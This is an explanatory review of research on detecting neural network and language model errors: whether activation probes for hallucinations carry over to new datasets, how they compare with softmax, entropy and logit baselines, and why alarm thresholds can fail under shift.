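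The researchers link the difference between the two networks to how their activations cluster. When VGG-13 was trained on many classes, each class's activations clustered tightly around their mean, so closeness to a typical class member was a good sign that an input came from the training distribution. The fine-tuned transformer's classes were looser, possibly because it kept some structure from pretraining on other images. The study used small images and tested only the last hidden layer, and using earlier layers might change the ranking.

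Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores against all the main sources of failure together, and a simple softmax score did best overall. This is compatible with the later ranking, because a score can do worse than specialised detectors on distant shifts and still come first overall if it ranks ordinary errors well, which those detectors do not.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe two benchmarks on medical images that show a similar split. In the first, which tested 24 shift detectors on 14 datasets, detectors based on activations beat those based on probabilities in most cases. The second measured how well confidence scores detected a classifier's wrong answers under realistic changes, such as images from a different hospital's equipment. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat MSP.

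## Whether a trained probe keeps working on new data

Users need an error detector most when inputs change, but a probe can fail on new inputs because its weights, offset and choice of layer all depend on its own training data. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy have no fitted parameters of their own, so they avoid this problem, but they can still fail because the network may be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. A baseline fitted to the network's outputs is also affected by this overconfidence, and its fitted parameters may not suit the new data.

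Suppose a language model gets 80% of chemistry questions wrong and 20% of history questions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a probe that only recognises chemistry has an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting errors. If the next dataset contains only geography questions, recognising chemistry doesn't help and the AUROC falls to about 0.50. Testing on the first dataset cannot reveal this problem, even if it shares no questions with the training set.

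### What each test isolates

Researchers use several tests of whether a probe carries over to new data, and a failure means something different in each.

| Test | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one dataset, test on another | Topic, format, answer length and often the grading method, all at once | The probe is unsafe to reuse, for reasons the test cannot separate |
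| Leave one type of error out of training | The kind of failure | The probe learned signs of particular failures (as Gorbett and Blanchard's image detector seems to have done) |
| Reword the inputs, keep the old probe | The wording, but not the facts | The probe depends on wording |
| Reword the inputs, train a new probe | The wording and the probe | The activations themselves no longer separate the cases well |

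Results on negated statements show why the last two tests need separating. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on negated versions of those statements. When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, the AUROC was as high as before, so the activations still held the information that the old probes had failed to detect.

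### A probe that can recognise the task

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a language model's activations or attention. They began with RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked hallucinations in three kinds of text: answers to questions about a passage, news summaries, and descriptions of businesses based on JSON data. In Llama-2-7B's responses, the annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

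A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore has an AUROC of 0.712 on the whole dataset. SAPLMA, the activation classifier from 2023, scored 0.704. ReDeEP, which measures how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its layers alter the prediction, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version. A linear probe could also perfectly distinguish JSON prompts from the others, so any probe trained on all three tasks could have used this shortcut.

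Dubanowska and colleagues then tested logistic regressions on a second dataset, SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, all tasks | 0.795 |
| RAGTruth, all tasks | SQuAD | 0.514 |
| RAGTruth, questions only | SQuAD | 0.509 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.686 |
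| SQuAD | RAGTruth, all tasks | 0.448 |
| SQuAD | RAGTruth, questions only | 0.506 |

The probes did not transfer even between the two sets of questions about passages, but those sets also differ in how their answers were labelled. Human annotators judged the RAGTruth answers, while a larger language model graded the SQuAD answers against reference answers.

Some of these drops may come from the probes' thresholds rather than their rankings. For several of the logistic regressions, the paper lists AUROC and recall values that are identical to four decimal places. This happens if AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions and recall is averaged over both classes. A probe that flags every answer in the new dataset would then get an AUROC of exactly 0.50, even if it still ranked errors above correct answers. The probe trained on all of RAGTruth had an F1 score (a combination of precision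 and recall) of only 0.33 on SQuAD, lower than coin flips would give, which suggests that it gave most answers the same label.

The rankings probably got worse too. SAPLMA's AUROC fell from 0.749 on RAGTruth to 0.552 on SQuAD, and it does not match SAPLMA's recall, which suggests that it was calculated from real scores. ReDeEP's AUROC on SQuAD was only 0.516, but it was equally poor in the paper's ordinary SQuAD evaluation, so this is weak evidence about transfer.

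Dubanowska and colleagues did not test entropy or token probability on SQuAD. Their results are a reason to distrust a transferred probe, but they don't show that either of these measures would have worked better.

### Similar skills and the logit baseline

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* compares transferred probes with an output score that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer tokens. Using four language models, the researchers trained linear error probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on six of the datasets, with each probe tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

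| Dataset | Task | Probe | Lowest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Movies | Naming the actor who played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Math | Arithmetic problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 0.97 | 0.87 |

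Over all ten datasets, the probes averaged 0.87 and the lowest logit averaged 0.68. On datasets they had not been trained on, most probes still scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the lowest logit and lost most of the large advantage they had on familiar data.

The test favoured the probes in two ways. The researchers used each test dataset's own labels to choose the best layer and token, which a user with new, unlabelled data could not do. They also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so a score of 0.40 became 0.60. To get that 0.60, a user would have to know in advance to reverse the probe's ranking.

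Probes did transfer between some datasets that require similar skills, such as factual recall (TriviaQA, Movies and HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts) or common-sense reasoning. The transfer between factual-recall datasets is more impressive, because the lowest logit already had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on them. On the common-sense datasets, its AUROCs were close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.54, so a transferred probe could beat it and still be a poor detector. The researchers could not explain why probes transferred better from TriviaQA to arithmetic than from arithmetic to TriviaQA.

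Some researchers conclude that language models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways, while Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 for a representation of truth that stays consistent across tasks. Haller and colleagues describe this disagreement. Poor transfer alone cannot resolve it, because a probe may rely on a shortcut in its training data even when the activations also contain a more general sign of error.

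Probes lose less performance when the new data differs less from the training data. *HACK* (2025) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations under one prompt setting and tested it under others, where the model produced different hallucinations. On TriviaQA, the probe performed within 5% of probes trained on the test setting. The questions still came from one dataset, so a probe could keep using any link between topic and error.

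*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result more favourable to probes, which outperformed two output scores, token entropy and perplexity, on four datasets. The probes were trained on long answers in which a language model with web search had checked each named entity, whereas neither output score was trained on labelled errors.

### Unfamiliar wording

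Haller and colleagues studied how activations change when statements look less like a model's training text. They took true and false statements from four datasets and altered them with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order, or translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so poor results could not come from using a probe trained on the original statements.

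They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement was to the model. Training raises the probability a model assigns to text like its training data, which lowers that text's perplexity. High perplexity therefore suggests that the model has rarely seen anything like the statement. This measure is useful because it doesn't require access to the training data, which developers rarely publish.

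OLMo, a family of open models, is an exception. Haller and colleagues counted how often each statement's six-token sequences appeared in OLMo's training text. Across the altered versions of one dataset, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the average count. The pattern also held when they used these counts instead of perplexity.

On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, all three detectors tested on Llama-3.1-8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 but got worse as perplexity rose. The fitted slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for a small neural network and −0.64 for P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether the statement is true. In this test, the output-based score deteriorated faster than the probes, even though it had no fitted weights.

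The comparison came out differently for larger models. The neural network's slope steepened to −1.53 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size. P(True) needs a separate prompt, so these results aren't evidence of how rewording would affect MSP or the entropy of an ordinary answer.

Translation was the one change that barely raised perplexity but still lowered the AUROC considerably, so a probe does not necessarily work on inputs that look familiar. Some of the alterations may also have made labels wrong, since a typo in a date, for example, can turn a true statement into a false one.

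The detectors classified these benchmark statements as true or false, which is different from detecting a model's own errors. The results suggest that if rewording weakens the information in the activations, retraining an error probe may recover only part of the lost performance.

### Training on disagreement instead of correctness

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, changed the probe's target. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers to a question would disagree in meaning, then used the prediction as a sign of error. The labels require no correct answers:

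1. Let the model give its most likely answer and store the hidden activation.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculate their semantic entropy.
3. Choose the cut-off that best divides the entropies into a high cluster and a low one, and label each question accordingly.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the stored activation.

The sampling is necessary only for training. Afterwards, the probe needs the activation from a single answer, or even just from the prompt.

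Kossen and colleagues compared the disagreement probes with probes trained on correctness, using four question-answering datasets. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the two kinds detected errors about equally well, with average differences ranging from −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points of AUROC across models. On new datasets, the disagreement probes did better for every model.

| Model | Answers | Lead of the disagreement probe on new datasets (points) | Standard error |
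|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | Short | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Full sentence | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Full sentence | 6.2 | 1.9 |

According to the paper's appendix, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three, but according to a figure caption, it was trained on every dataset except the test dataset. Either way, none of the probe's training examples came from the test dataset.

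Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Disagreement among a model's answers is a property of the model, so its activations may represent this more directly than agreement with an outside answer key. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model often gets wrong, which does not help with new subjects. The first explanation fits another result in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. On TriviaQA, probes detected questions to which a model gave many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but their AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

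Overfitting could account for part of the gap. For these comparisons, Kossen and colleagues concatenated the activations of five layers, which gave each probe 20,480 inputs for Llama-2-7B, and trained on at most 2,000 examples. They used their software's default regularization penalty, and a stronger one might have helped the correctness probes, especially if their labels were noisier.

A probe trained to predict disagreement among a model's answers can miss errors that the model repeats. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* gives an example in which Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30 and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The entropy is only 0.15, so even a perfect disagreement probe would give this question a low error score. In this hand-picked case, a probe trained on correctness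 selected "Blaenavon" from the 30 answers.

Semantic entropy computed by sampling still detected errors better than the probes on new datasets, as did the average token probability over ten sampled answers. Kossen and colleagues therefore recommend their probes as a substitute for sampling that takes less compute, not as the most accurate detector.

Later results for disagreement probes are less favourable, though none of the studies repeated the transfer test. Dubanowska and colleagues report that on RAGTruth, a disagreement probe had an AUROC of 0.714 for Llama-2-7B, almost the same as the rule that flags business descriptions. For Llama-3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.700, below the rule's 0.728. The soft-target probes described earlier, which predict a model's error rate on each question, also beat disagreement probes by wide margins on two question sets.

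### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Changing what a probe is trained to predict is the best-supported way to improve transfer without new labels, since the disagreement probe performed best in all six of Kossen and colleagues' comparisons. Those comparisons covered only factual questions, which the models answered briefly and without a supporting passage, so they provide no evidence about arithmetic or common-sense reasoning.

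Mixed training sets are a plausible remedy, and *LLMs Know More Than They Show* recommends exploring them, but a probe trained on all three RAGTruth tasks did no better on SQuAD than one trained only on RAGTruth's questions. Mixing can also create a shortcut when error rates differ between tasks, because the probe can predict errors partly by identifying the task. Weighting the training examples so that every task has the same error rate would remove that shortcut.

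There is little direct evidence that stronger regularisation helps a probe keep working on new data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that tuning the penalty and compressing the activations to their leading principal components were interchangeable, with the tuned penalty marginally ahead. Both methods make it harder for a probe to fit noise, but they would not reliably remove a shortcut as strong as the JSON format, which a linear probe can detect perfectly and which predicts the training labels.

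*CrossHallu* (2026) tested detectors across languages and subject areas. Adding hidden activations to output probabilities helped a great deal in some settings and made the results slightly worse in others. A combined detector learns how much weight to give each part, and Gorbett and Blanchard's tests with left-out failures suggest that the right weights may differ on new data.

The most dependable remedy is to label some of the new data and train a probe on it. On SQuAD, a probe trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.514 for one trained on RAGTruth. Labelling takes time, and the user has to notice that the data has changed. Checking whether the old probe still beats entropy takes fewer labelled examples than training a new one, so a small sample can be enough.

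### Why an alarm threshold can fail when AUROC does not

AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, while an alarm that goes off above a threshold also depends on their values. If a probe gives scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50 to four correct answers and 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 to four errors, the error has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs of an error and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold of 0.6 catches three of the four errors and raises no false alarms.

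A new dataset might shift all the scores without changing their order. The table shows what happens if they all halve or all move halfway towards 1.

| Scores | AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Halved | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Halfway to 1 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A change in writing style or prompt format could shift a linear probe's scores without changing how it ranks inputs. This happens if the change moves every activation by the same vector *v*, because the score before the final σ function then changes by *w*·*v* for every input, where *w* is the probe's weight vector.

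In Dubanowska and colleagues' tests of ReDeEP on Llama-3-8B, AUROC and recall changed by different amounts when the settings came from another dataset. On RAGTruth, settings tuned on Dolly lowered AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.723, but recall fell from 0.80 to 0.64. On Dolly, settings tuned on RAGTruth lowered AUROC from 0.622 to 0.501, no better than chance, while recall stayed at 0.87 because the threshold was low enough to flag most answers.

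MSP and entropy have the same weakness once someone sets a threshold for them, because the threshold is fitted to old data. Users can partly correct for this without labels by flagging a fixed share of recent inputs. In the example, flagging the three highest scores catches three errors with no false alarms in every row of the table. But a fixed share keeps the number of alarms constant even when the model starts making more mistakes, so users still have to check some of the unflagged answers.
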